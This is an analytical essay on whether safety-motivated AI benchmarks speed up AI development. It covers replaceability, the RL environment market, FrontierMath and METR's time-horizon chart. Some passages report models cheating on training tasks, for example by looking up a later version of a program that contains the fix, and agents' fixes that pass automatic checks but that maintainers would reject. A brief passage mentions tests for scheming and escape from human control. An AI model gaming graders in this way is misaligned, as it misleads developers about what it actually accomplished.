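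There is also no standard set of benchmarks that every company must report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading developers tend to publish results that show their models' strengths. A company has little reason to adopt a second bias test on which its model might do worse.

### The case for undersupply

Some people who work on AI governance believe the market for benchmarks leaves important gaps. One argued in a forum post that good safety benchmarks would not appear quickly enough by default, so building them should be a high priority. Benchmarks were common in most of machine learning but rare in AI safety, where they might measure traits such as honesty or a tendency to seek power. A commenter replied that the Center for AI Safety was offering up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas. The prizes suggest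 that safety organisations, at least, expected too few good ideas without a subsidy.

This argument applies mainly to benchmarks that measure how safely a system behaves. It has little bearing on whether someone would have built another test of coding or office work, which companies have commercial reasons to measure.

Open Philanthropy funded agent benchmarks because of a shortage of capability tests. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced the call on 10 November 2023, when most existing benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions for chatbots. Of the few that tested agents, some used video games or text adventures, and most of the rest used simple chores such as looking up a piece of information on the web.

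The gap was real but new, so builders had had little time to fill it. Open Philanthropy described agents built from language models as very new and their impact so far as limited. It named MLAgentBench, then about a month old, as an example of a project it would consider. OpenAI closed part of the gap when it released MLE-bench 11 months after the call, and TheAgentCompany appeared two months later with Open Philanthropy's support. The gap in 2023 was therefore not proof that nobody else would fill it.

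The second call, from February 2025, is harder to explain away. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Many benchmarks existed by then, but Open Philanthropy considered them too easy or too far removed from the dangers that mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, did not test whether a model could discover serious unknown flaws in software.

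A call for proposals is meant to persuade people to apply, so it isn't a neutral survey of the field. Still, the funder offered grants of up to $5 million for harder tests, which it had little reason to do if it expected them to appear anyway. It wanted tasks that would challenge the best human experts and take them days or more. Benchmarks can therefore be plentiful overall but scarce among the hardest tests, which are the most useful as both warnings and targets.

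### Where a substitute is likely

A substitute is most likely when companies can sell the ability a benchmark tests and builders can collect tasks cheaply. Mazeika and colleagues gathered about 550 freelance projects at an average price of $41, or roughly $22,500 in total, before the cost of checking and grading them. Kaggle's competitions were already online. Commercial evaluators also have a motive to build benchmarks. Bencheck and colleagues call good benchmarking "essential for effective hill climbing" (improving a model's score step by step), and AI companies now buy similar graded tasks for training. For coding, office work and the more routine parts of machine learning, someone else would almost certainly build a test.

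Fewer groups can build a benchmark when each task needs weeks of scarce expertise. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the marking scheme for each paper in PaperBench with one of that paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They found it hard to train other people to do this, and warned that others would have trouble repeating the process. Xu and colleagues, with far fewer resources than OpenAI, spent about 3,000 person-hours on TheAgentCompany and still couldn't afford to test human professionals. Another AI company or a well-funded non-profit could plausibly build a demanding benchmark of AI research if the original builder didn't, but a university group is much less likely to. AI companies have a strong incentive to build one, since a model that is good at AI research would speed up their own work.

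A substitute benchmark can be too expensive to build even when there is demand for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that someone had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A single flaw would cost more than twice as much as all the freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues bought. Cisco did build a new test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them, but kept it internal.

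A substitute benchmark is least likely for abilities that are dangerous but hard to sell. Open Philanthropy's second call asked for tests of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people overseeing it, and of other skills that would help a system escape human control. There is some evidence that others come to depend on tests that safety funders pay for. When the British and American governments' AI safety institutes examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, they used LAB-Bench, Cybench and tasks from METR, which Open Philanthropy cites as achievements of its first call. Without these, the institutes might have built more tests themselves, but they would have had to find the staff and time.

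The claim that someone else would have built the benchmark is therefore most believable for commercially valuable abilities, which are also the ones where critics most fear acceleration. Someone who builds a test for scheming has much less reason to think others would have built it, but companies also have less to gain from making their models better at scheming.

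## Whether AI companies need outsiders' benchmarks to improve their models

Judging premise 2, that AI companies already have targets of their own, requires knowing how developers use tests. The Allen Institute for AI gives an unusually full account of this. It is a non-profit that publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones.

### How a developer uses tests

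Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Before pretraining, they have to decide how much of the collection should be code, scientific papers or web pages about each topic. They can't afford to train a full-sized model on every possible mixture, so they try the mixtures on small models.

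*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute chose the mixture of training data for a recent family of models. The team trained many small models, each on a different mixture. These had 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The largest finished model has 32 billion, about a thousand times as many. The team's rule of thumb was to train five small models for every category of data, so 24 topics of web page would take about 120 models. The team scored each small model on a set of test tasks, used the results to predict how other mixtures would perform, and picked the one with the best predicted average score.

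Models this small do no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and coding, so counting their correct answers does little to distinguish them. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives it a probability of 1 in 100 will usually still get the question wrong, but it is closer to getting it right than a model that gives it 1 in 10,000. Their measure, bits per byte, is the negative logarithm of this probability divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better.

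In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how far developers can trust such small experiments. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random starting points. In about 80% of comparisons, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. When they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct answer, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several well-known benchmarks, with only 0.01% of the computing power. A developer can therefore make most of these choices correctly with very little computing power, as long as it has a suitable test.

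Some tests are much more suitable than others. In the same experiments, a set of easy school science questions identified the better dataset even with tiny models, while a set of yes-or-no questions was almost no help until the models were full-sized. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that small experiments are most reliable when a benchmark's scores differ widely between models and vary little at random. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), seemingly minor changes in how developers run a test can lead them to very different decisions.

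A better benchmark could therefore change what a company builds, but developers can sometimes get the same improvement from the tests they already have. *Signal and Noise* found that selected parts of existing benchmarks, some with fewer than half the questions, gave better guidance than the full versions.

Developers keep testing after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model side by side for 36 hours to choose one setting, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and combining them. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model attempts each task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. If a developer's test exposes a weakness, the developer can write similar tasks and train the model on them directly.

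### One final score or hundreds of experiments

Training and evaluating the first version of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. If an outside organisation had tested only the finished model, the team would have learned how well their decisions had worked together, but not which ones had helped, and they would already have spent the money. With a test they could run themselves, they could compare a hundred small models before the main training run began.

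A developer can use a final score to decide what to work on in the next model. But the score arrives once every few months, and the developer has to find the cause of a poor result some other way. A benchmark builder who keeps the tasks private and tests only released models can give the public most of the same information while helping developers much less.

Testing AI models thoroughly can be expensive for a benchmark builder. During the FrontierMath dispute, a forum participant who defended Epoch AI doubted that it had the staff to get the best performance out of other companies' models. The participant estimated that OpenAI had spent about $400,000 running its model on a well-known reasoning test, enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI.

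Access on demand also matters less for very hard tests early in development. A model with 30 million parameters can't do any of the research engineering in RE-Bench, so it would score zero whatever data mixture it was trained on. Developers can use such a test mainly later, to compare versions of an already capable model. Written solutions could make a hard test useful earlier, because a developer could measure the probability a small model assigns to them, as Ettinger and colleagues did with easier questions. A benchmark builder who wants to limit the help to developers therefore has a reason to withhold the solutions even after publishing the problems.

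### What companies can buy

AI companies now buy large numbers of reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which combine a simulated workspace with graded tasks. An environment might consist of a copy of Excel, an instruction to summarise sales figures by region, and a program that checks the result. A company can use the same environment to train a model or to test it, so the market for environments gives some idea of how easily a company could replace a public benchmark.

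In early 2026, Barber and Denain described this market in Epoch AI's newsletter, with input from 18 people at environment suppliers, leading AI companies and newer ones. Several of these people said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000 and, rarely, $20,000. One supplier's founder said contracts were often worth at least $1 million per quarter, while a researcher at a newer AI company had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

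At these prices, 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000. A leading company could therefore match most benchmarks in size for about what it pays a single supplier in a quarter. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

An employee of one supplier estimated that customers asked for environments for reinforcement learning 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. AI companies would probably order more tests if they were badly short of them. But this is one person's estimate, and companies might be building tests themselves. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently. Barber and Denain give several reasons for this, including that companies avoid paying the supplier's profit margin and keep their training priorities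 secret. Companies also have their own experts in some fields, such as AI research, so they need outsiders least for tests of how well models do AI research, the ability that most worries many safety researchers.

Two founders independently said that a company pays four to five times as much for an environment if the supplier agrees not to sell it to anyone else. This premium might show that companies highly value tasks their rivals don't have, in which case a public benchmark would be a poor replacement for a private one. But the supplier's lost sales to perhaps four or five other customers could explain the whole premium.

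The market kept growing during 2026. Mercor, which built two of the benchmarks of professional work described earlier, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. They cover all of Mercor's training data and evaluation work, so they overstate its sales of tests. The article also mentions investors' concern that the large AI companies might do more of this work themselves.

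*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a much smaller supplier that closely connects testing and training. Halluminate tests models on financial work to find where they fail, then builds environments to train away those weaknesses. In August it released a benchmark of 88 tasks involved in investigating a company before buying it, on which the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. According to its chief executive, Jerry Wu, four of the top five American companies that keep their models closed are paying customers, and annualized revenue is in the tens of millions of dollars.

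Halluminate's success counts against the idea that leading AI companies can find all of their models' weaknesses alone. But it supports the replaceability argument as a whole, because Halluminate would presumably sell its services even if nobody built benchmarks for safety reasons. Premise 2 is therefore more believable if it covers tests that AI companies can buy as well as those they write themselves.

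### The shortage of good tasks

AI companies can buy tasks from suppliers, but good ones are harder to get. A founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was "the number one bottleneck", because managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. A researcher complained that many suppliers produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

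Models often find ways to cheat. When a task asks a model to fix a bug in an old version of a program, for example, the model may look up a later version that contains the fix. Suppliers check tasks repeatedly to prevent this. They also have to get the difficulty right. If a model's attempts all fail or all succeed, reinforcement learning can't separate better strategies from worse ones, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

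A company that trains on a poor task wastes computing power as well as the purchase price. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, estimated that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing power, which is more than most tasks cost. A company could therefore gain a lot from a public benchmark whose builder has already found the mistakes, even if it could afford to commission its own. One interviewee said the best task creators were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." If so, safety-motivated builders have a skill that AI companies are short of, and premise 2 is weaker than it seems from the prices.

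But a benchmark contains too few tasks to meet much of this need. RE-Bench has seven, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Tasks also go out of date quickly. Wu estimated that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for training leading models.

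Developers may learn more from a benchmark's design than from its tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a public test that asks models to fix real bugs in software. A fix counts if the program passes the checks it used to fail and still passes the rest. This grading method works for almost any program with such checks, so others can apply it to new material. SWE-rebench, a later benchmark, automated the process and extracted 21,336 usable tasks from about 450,000 changes that programmers had made to public software.

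Kourabi and Patel expect AI companies to use similar methods to produce their training tasks. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed used SWE-bench Verified's technical terms for the two kinds of check to describe early coding environments. This evidence suggests that estimates of how much a benchmark speeds up development should include more than the effect of training directly on its tasks. It doesn't prove that the companies needed SWE-bench Verified, since programmers have long used such checks to see whether a fix works.

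### Leaders and followers

Premise 2 refers to AI companies in general, but they don't share their internal tests. If OpenAI has an excellent private test of research skills, a public one may add little to OpenAI's work but greatly help a competitor that has no similar test.

The Allen Institute, for example, relies on other people's benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used 43 tasks to guide the development of Olmo 3's base models and held back four benchmarks to check the results after release. They created a few of the tests but took most from public benchmarks, including MMLU and well-known sets of mathematics and coding problems. They estimated the cost of the 56-day training run at $2.75 million. Paying $2,000 each for 300 new tasks would have added more than a fifth to that cost. The same purchase would hardly matter to a company that can consider spending $1 billion on environments.

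Volunteers and start-ups also turn public benchmarks into training material that any developer can use. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered to pay people to build them, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A leading company could quickly do the conversion itself, so this work probably helps developers with fewer engineers most.

Trailing companies may also use benchmarks differently. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good work, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. For such a company, a benchmark's worked solutions could be more useful than its scores.

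However, some followers have other sources. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, another large supplier, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments played a huge part in improving their models, but they cite no documents to support this. In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cited two people who said that Mercor would open an office in Asia to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. In the same month, Mercor's chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that developers of open models were adopting the services Mercor had built for leading AI companies. Foody has an interest in making the market sound large, but well-funded followers can evidently buy much of what they need, though universities and small non-profits usually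 can't.

The monthly acceleration a in the displacement formula may therefore be close to zero for a leading company and much larger for a small developer. Someone who mainly cares how soon the most powerful systems arrive can give premise 2 more weight than someone who cares how many developers can build dangerous systems. But helping developers who are behind can still make the most powerful systems arrive sooner, if leading companies respond to closer competition by moving faster.

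### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best test of whether AI companies need outsiders' benchmarks, because OpenAI paid Epoch AI, an outside organisation, to build it. Epoch AI had begun with a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman, then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark. OpenAI also provided some technical expertise, and received ownership of the 300 problems in return for its support.

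Under the contract, Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test whenever it liked, while its competitors could only learn how their finished models had scored. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI was still finalising this set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a result.

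Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required the company's permission to disclose its support. Epoch AI received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in an update to its paper on 20 December, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

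In January, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on a forum that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing it earlier. But Epoch AI later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

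Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Critics asked for a written agreement, though one contributor doubted this would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether the company was complying. Other critics thought the main danger was that OpenAI could keep its promise and still use the problems to choose between methods, as Ettinger and colleagues did with their development tasks.

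An OpenAI employee replied that the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. One of the critics found this plausible for o3, because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before announcing that model. The employee's statement did not cover later models, and OpenAI went on to commission a set of even harder problems.

The case supports premise 1 better than premise 2. OpenAI was willing to pay for hard mathematics problems, so it could have offered the money to someone else if Epoch AI had refused. But a company whose own tests already met its needs would have had less reason to buy 300 more problems. OpenAI may have wanted a result that the public would take seriously, which no internal test could provide. It made the FrontierMath score a highlight of the o3 launch, and the score impressed people partly because they believed that an independent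 organisation controlled the problems. The purchase alone doesn't show how much OpenAI wanted a research tool and how much it wanted publicity.

The substitute would also have depended on who was willing to write it. Some mathematicians contributed because they believed they were helping the world notice dangerous progress, and forum participants expected that some would have refused to work for OpenAI. Another participant pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a non-profit than they would from OpenAI. One contributor guessed early on that an AI company was behind the project and drafted an email withdrawing, but never sent it and later thought staying had been the right decision. Nobody has published a count of how many others would have left.

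OpenAI could probably have overcome some of this reluctance by paying more. But without Epoch AI's reputation for independence, recruiting contributors might have taken longer or produced weaker problems. A safety-motivated builder considering a similar contract can't assume that the company would get the same work elsewhere, because the builder is partly selling the trust of contributors who might not have worked for the company directly.

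## Whether a substitute would match it in quality and prestige

Part of premise 3 is that the substitute would be about as good and as prominent as the original. A benchmark's quality is how well it measures the ability its builder had in mind. A good one has realistic tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart, sound grading, and results from humans on the same tasks. Its prestige is how widely companies, investors and reporters use its scores to compare models.

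Quality determines how well a benchmark guides developers, and prestige how much competition and investment it attracts. The substitute's relative strength, q in the displacement formula, therefore has two parts:

q = wu + (1 − w)v

Here w is the share of the original's acceleration that comes from guiding developers, and the rest comes from competition and investment. The substitute would be u times as useful to developers as the original and would attract v times as much competition and investment. If w = 0.5, a substitute that is 90% as useful to developers but attracts only 20% as much competition and investment has a q of 0.55. In the earlier example of a nearly certain substitute that arrives a month late, lowering q from 1 to 0.55 raises the builder's remaining effect from 1.6 months' worth to about 6.3.

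### Human times and sound grading

Builders often leave out the expensive parts of a good benchmark, such as human results. Four of the nine benchmarks of machine learning research and professional work compared earlier had none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, argues that measuring time horizons more widely requires benchmarks that report how long the tasks take people, "not just more benchmarks". Some rivals to METR's chart give human times, but a commenter at Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that many were guesses by the people who labelled the tasks.

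Grading is another weak point, even in popular benchmarks. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' fixes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. A developer that trains a model to pass such checks may be rewarding code that maintainers would not accept.

If AI models could design good evaluations, substitutes would be easier to produce. METR tried this in November 2026, but its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People can still produce good tasks quite quickly. One volunteer wrote METR a task that takes a human about 20 hours, and said that creating it took less time than that. Most of the volunteer's effort went into putting the task in METR's format and finding and managing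 someone to try it out. A company with money and staff could easily take over that work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a useful test of premise 3 because it is very prestigious and its weaknesses are well documented. Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the project, which METR published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks range from a few seconds of human work to about ten hours. As Rein explained on AXRP, one of the shortest is to identify which of several files probably contains a password. One of the longest is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled the part that represents words as numbers.

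METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

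Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, it succeeds a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon and a fifth of the time on tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may not be able to do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and no need for knowledge of an employer's earlier work.

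### Fourteen tasks

In 2025, the leading models had horizons between about one and four hours. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in this range. When METR published its paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours. The post's author suspected that most of those six were hacking puzzles, and that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models to hack. If so, Anthropic's caution noticeably lowered its model's score on a closely watched benchmark.

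Most of the tasks longer than a minute came from HCAST, a METR benchmark whose paper describes each task's topic. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could therefore order similar tasks from a supplier. The post didn't accuse any company of doing this, because companies already had other reasons to train models on machine learning and cybersecurity. But this made the chart a poor guide to abilities companies were not working on.

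One of the paper's main authors raised similar worries in a note for METR, stressing that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The paper used only about 170 tasks because METR preferred quality to quantity. Tasks and human attempts were so expensive that the team did only enough work to establish a sufficiently robust result. Most of the longer tasks had no successful human attempt, so the team relied on estimates of how long a human would take.

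The overall trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

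Even a steady trend may not mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

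METR has had trouble adding hard tasks fast enough. The larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) produced the update, and they say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

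AI companies buy graded tasks by the thousand, so they could surely have matched METR's 14 tasks. A substitute could therefore easily have been at least as good as METR's benchmark for guiding a leading developer.

### What a race does to quality

If several groups are working on the same benchmark, a substitute is more likely, but its builders may rush it. The best evidence on this comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. Each deposit comes with objective measures of how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data, so researchers can separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

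Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only what scientists knew before they started. Scientists were 60% more likely to be racing another team to publish structures at the 90th percentile of potential than structures at the 10th. They also finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

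To check whether important proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as potential rose, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive also planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

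For benchmarks, this means a higher p may come with a lower q. Rivals are most likely to build a test when the ability is important, but that is also when they are most likely to hurry. Someone who uses the replaceability argument shouldn't take the presence of many rivals as evidence that one of them would have built an equally good benchmark.

But the same pressure affects the safety-motivated builder. If the builder stayed out, one fewer team would be racing, and the others might take more care. A non-profit resembles the government-funded groups only if its donors don't mind whether it publishes first. METR chose to do the least work it could because of cost, which shows that benchmarks can have gaps even without a race.

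A flawed benchmark is harder to replace than a flawed protein structure once companies have got used to comparing scores on it. Hill and Stein found that later deposits of the same protein eventually recovered most of the quality lost to rushing, though they estimate that repeating the experiments has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. METR was able to add better tasks while keeping the name and chart that people already knew, but a rival with better tasks would have had to start out unknown.

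### Why prestige is hard to replace

A reporter can compare OpenAI's latest model with Google's only if both have a score on the same test, so each company that reports a benchmark gives the next a reason to report it too. A private test can't become a common standard, however good it is, because outsiders can't see the tasks or check that two companies ran it in the same way. OpenAI seems to have wanted FrontierMath partly for this reason.

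Public results also show competitors which methods work. After OpenAI's models did well on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, one forum participant argued that the scores had largely confirmed OpenAI's approach of giving models more time to reason before answering. The participant suspected many researchers who had doubted the approach would now change their strategies. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion with a private test, but it would have found it harder to convince anyone else. The participant was unsure whether such benchmarks did more harm than good, and thought the answer depended heavily on whether the big companies already had equally good internal ones.

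A benchmark's existing rivals may be obscure only because it took their place, so their obscurity doesn't show that a substitute would have lacked prestige. Reporters and investors wanted some way to follow AI progress in 2025. Without METR's chart, they would probably have settled on the best available alternative and talked about it more.

The attention a replacement would get depends partly on how it presents its results. METR reports progress in hours of human work, a measure that is easy to understand and has no upper limit. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* showed how much this matters. Across METR's tasks, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Converted to time horizons, the same results put Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice GPT-5 and three times o3. The commenter imagined a sceptic seeing only the percentages and complaining that a year of enormous investment had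 raised the score by only about ten points.

A substitute with the same tasks could therefore have been much less famous. To match METR's chart, somebody would have needed both the times humans took on the tasks and the idea of using those times as the scale. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for its role as a bellwether of AI progress. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which called the benchmark "the best benchmark currently available". People kept using the chart even though its flaws were public.

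### Whether the chart drove investment

The forum critic who conceded that companies could run similar tests internally still called the time horizon "approximately the last benchmark I want the labs to be optimizing". The benchmark measures how well models act on their own over long tasks, many of which resemble the work of improving AI. The critic feared that publishing it would encourage companies to compete on this ability.

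The METR researcher who replied, speaking personally, thought the world looked very different from how it would if the work had mainly driven investment in self-improving AI. In that case, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better at working on their own, and business customers would be choosing models by time horizon. Plans would leak, or companies would publish them, with targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

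METR staff would know if companies were asking them for advice, so this is fair evidence that developers don't treat the chart as a research plan. It is weaker evidence about whether the chart attracts investment, because an investor who reads about the chart and buys shares in an AI company has no reason to contact METR, and a company can spend the money without setting a target for its time horizon.

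An employee of a leading AI company answered in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks, because companies now have hundreds of millions of users, and ordinary users neither know nor care about the results. The employee added that the company did care about long tasks, and about AI research in particular, "but the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it."

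This is one employee's account, but it fits what METR has said about its own choices. Rein said on AXRP that METR measures software tasks partly because developers already focus on software. If METR chose tasks partly to follow the companies' priorities, rising scores are poor evidence that the companies followed METR. The employee's point was about ordinary users, though, and investors may care about benchmarks even if customers don't.

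*Measuring is not enough anymore*, published in June 2026, argues that investors did care. Its author believes that companies deliberately try to raise their time horizons, but offers no evidence and says the argument doesn't depend on it. Besides Sequoia, the essay cites an article in *The Atlantic* that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee's social media post calling the chart a "load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". The post is obviously exaggerated, but it would make little sense if few people in the industry knew the chart.

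In Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, the investors Pat Grady and Sonya Huang extended METR's trend to predict that agents would reliably do a day's worth of expert work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037. They could not have made this forecast from percentage scores. The forecast also went well beyond what METR had measured, since METR's usual figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time, and the longest tasks then took people hours.

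However, METR's trend takes up only one paragraph of a long essay. Grady and Huang were optimistic mainly because Claude Code and other coding agents had become much more capable in the preceding weeks. They would probably have been enthusiastic about AI without METR's chart, though their forecast might have been less striking. The essay is good evidence that the chart was prestigious, but weak evidence of how much it affected investment.

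*Measuring is not enough anymore* supports its comparison with Moore's law by quoting Gordon Moore, who called the law "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The METR researcher thought the comparison was limited, because chip companies could plan their next generation around Moore's law, whereas planning for a particular time horizon is much harder.

A commenter on the essay objected that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size and the data and computing power used to train it. The commenter sees these as closer to laws of physics, which don't depend on what anyone wants. But scaling laws don't describe how much computing power a company can afford. Rein thinks of the time horizon trend as something like an economic model, in which competing firms put in more and more resources. If a famous chart helps those firms raise money, it could speed up the trend without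 changing any scaling law.

### Making a benchmark less of a target

A safety-motivated builder can also try to make its benchmark a weaker target than the substitute would be. The METR researcher listed several choices METR had made in the original paper and on its website. METR doesn't colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard. It discusses the risks of AI in the paper, and has added warnings and follow-up studies about the limits of its results. It also keeps many tasks private, though mainly to stop models learning the answers in advance.

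Keeping the tasks private probably does the most to limit how much the benchmark helps developers. METR runs the tests itself, usually over at least one or two weeks, and publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A company also can't count on having a result to advertise. In mid-2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

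Other builders have often been less restrictive. OpenAI released the code for MLE-bench, and Mercor released everything in APEX-Agents. A commercial evaluator also has a reason to publish a leaderboard, because companies that rank well will advertise it. If one of these builders, rather than METR, had made the best-known test of long tasks, developers might have found it more useful, which would make u greater than 1. If METR's benchmark displaced such a rival, it slowed development a little.

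Others can undo the choices about presentation more easily. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's results among its own benchmark pages, and METR's raw data is public, so anyone can rank the models or colour them by company. Withholding the data would prevent this, but it would also have prevented the outside analyses that showed how few tasks the chart was based on. Keeping the tasks private also limits outside scrutiny. One critic on a forum wanted METR to release tasks once models had mastered them, so that outsiders could check the published horizons.

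The METR researcher also considered publishing results less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing under current conditions. Less publicity would directly reduce the chart's influence on investors, but it would also leave the public less informed. A worse benchmark might not have reduced that influence at all, since the chart became famous when only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered.

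## Whether building it earlier changes much

The last part of premise 3 is that the substitute would arrive about as early as the original. Suppose an equally strong substitute was certain to appear four months later. The builder has then only given developers the benchmark four months sooner, which advances AI by much less than four months. If developers gain one day of progress for every month they use the benchmark, AI ends up about four days ahead.

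### When a few months matter

Four days can still matter if something important happens on a fixed date. For example, a company might release a dangerous model just before a safety law takes effect instead of just after. The four-day lead does less harm if governments act in response to what AI can do, because faster progress would then bring the law forward too.

How much a short delay matters can depend on AI companies' training schedules. A benchmark released before a company decides how to train its next large model can influence that model, while one released a few weeks too late may have no influence until the model after. Releasing a benchmark earlier also has no effect while every model scores close to zero, since developers can't use the scores to tell a good change from a bad one.

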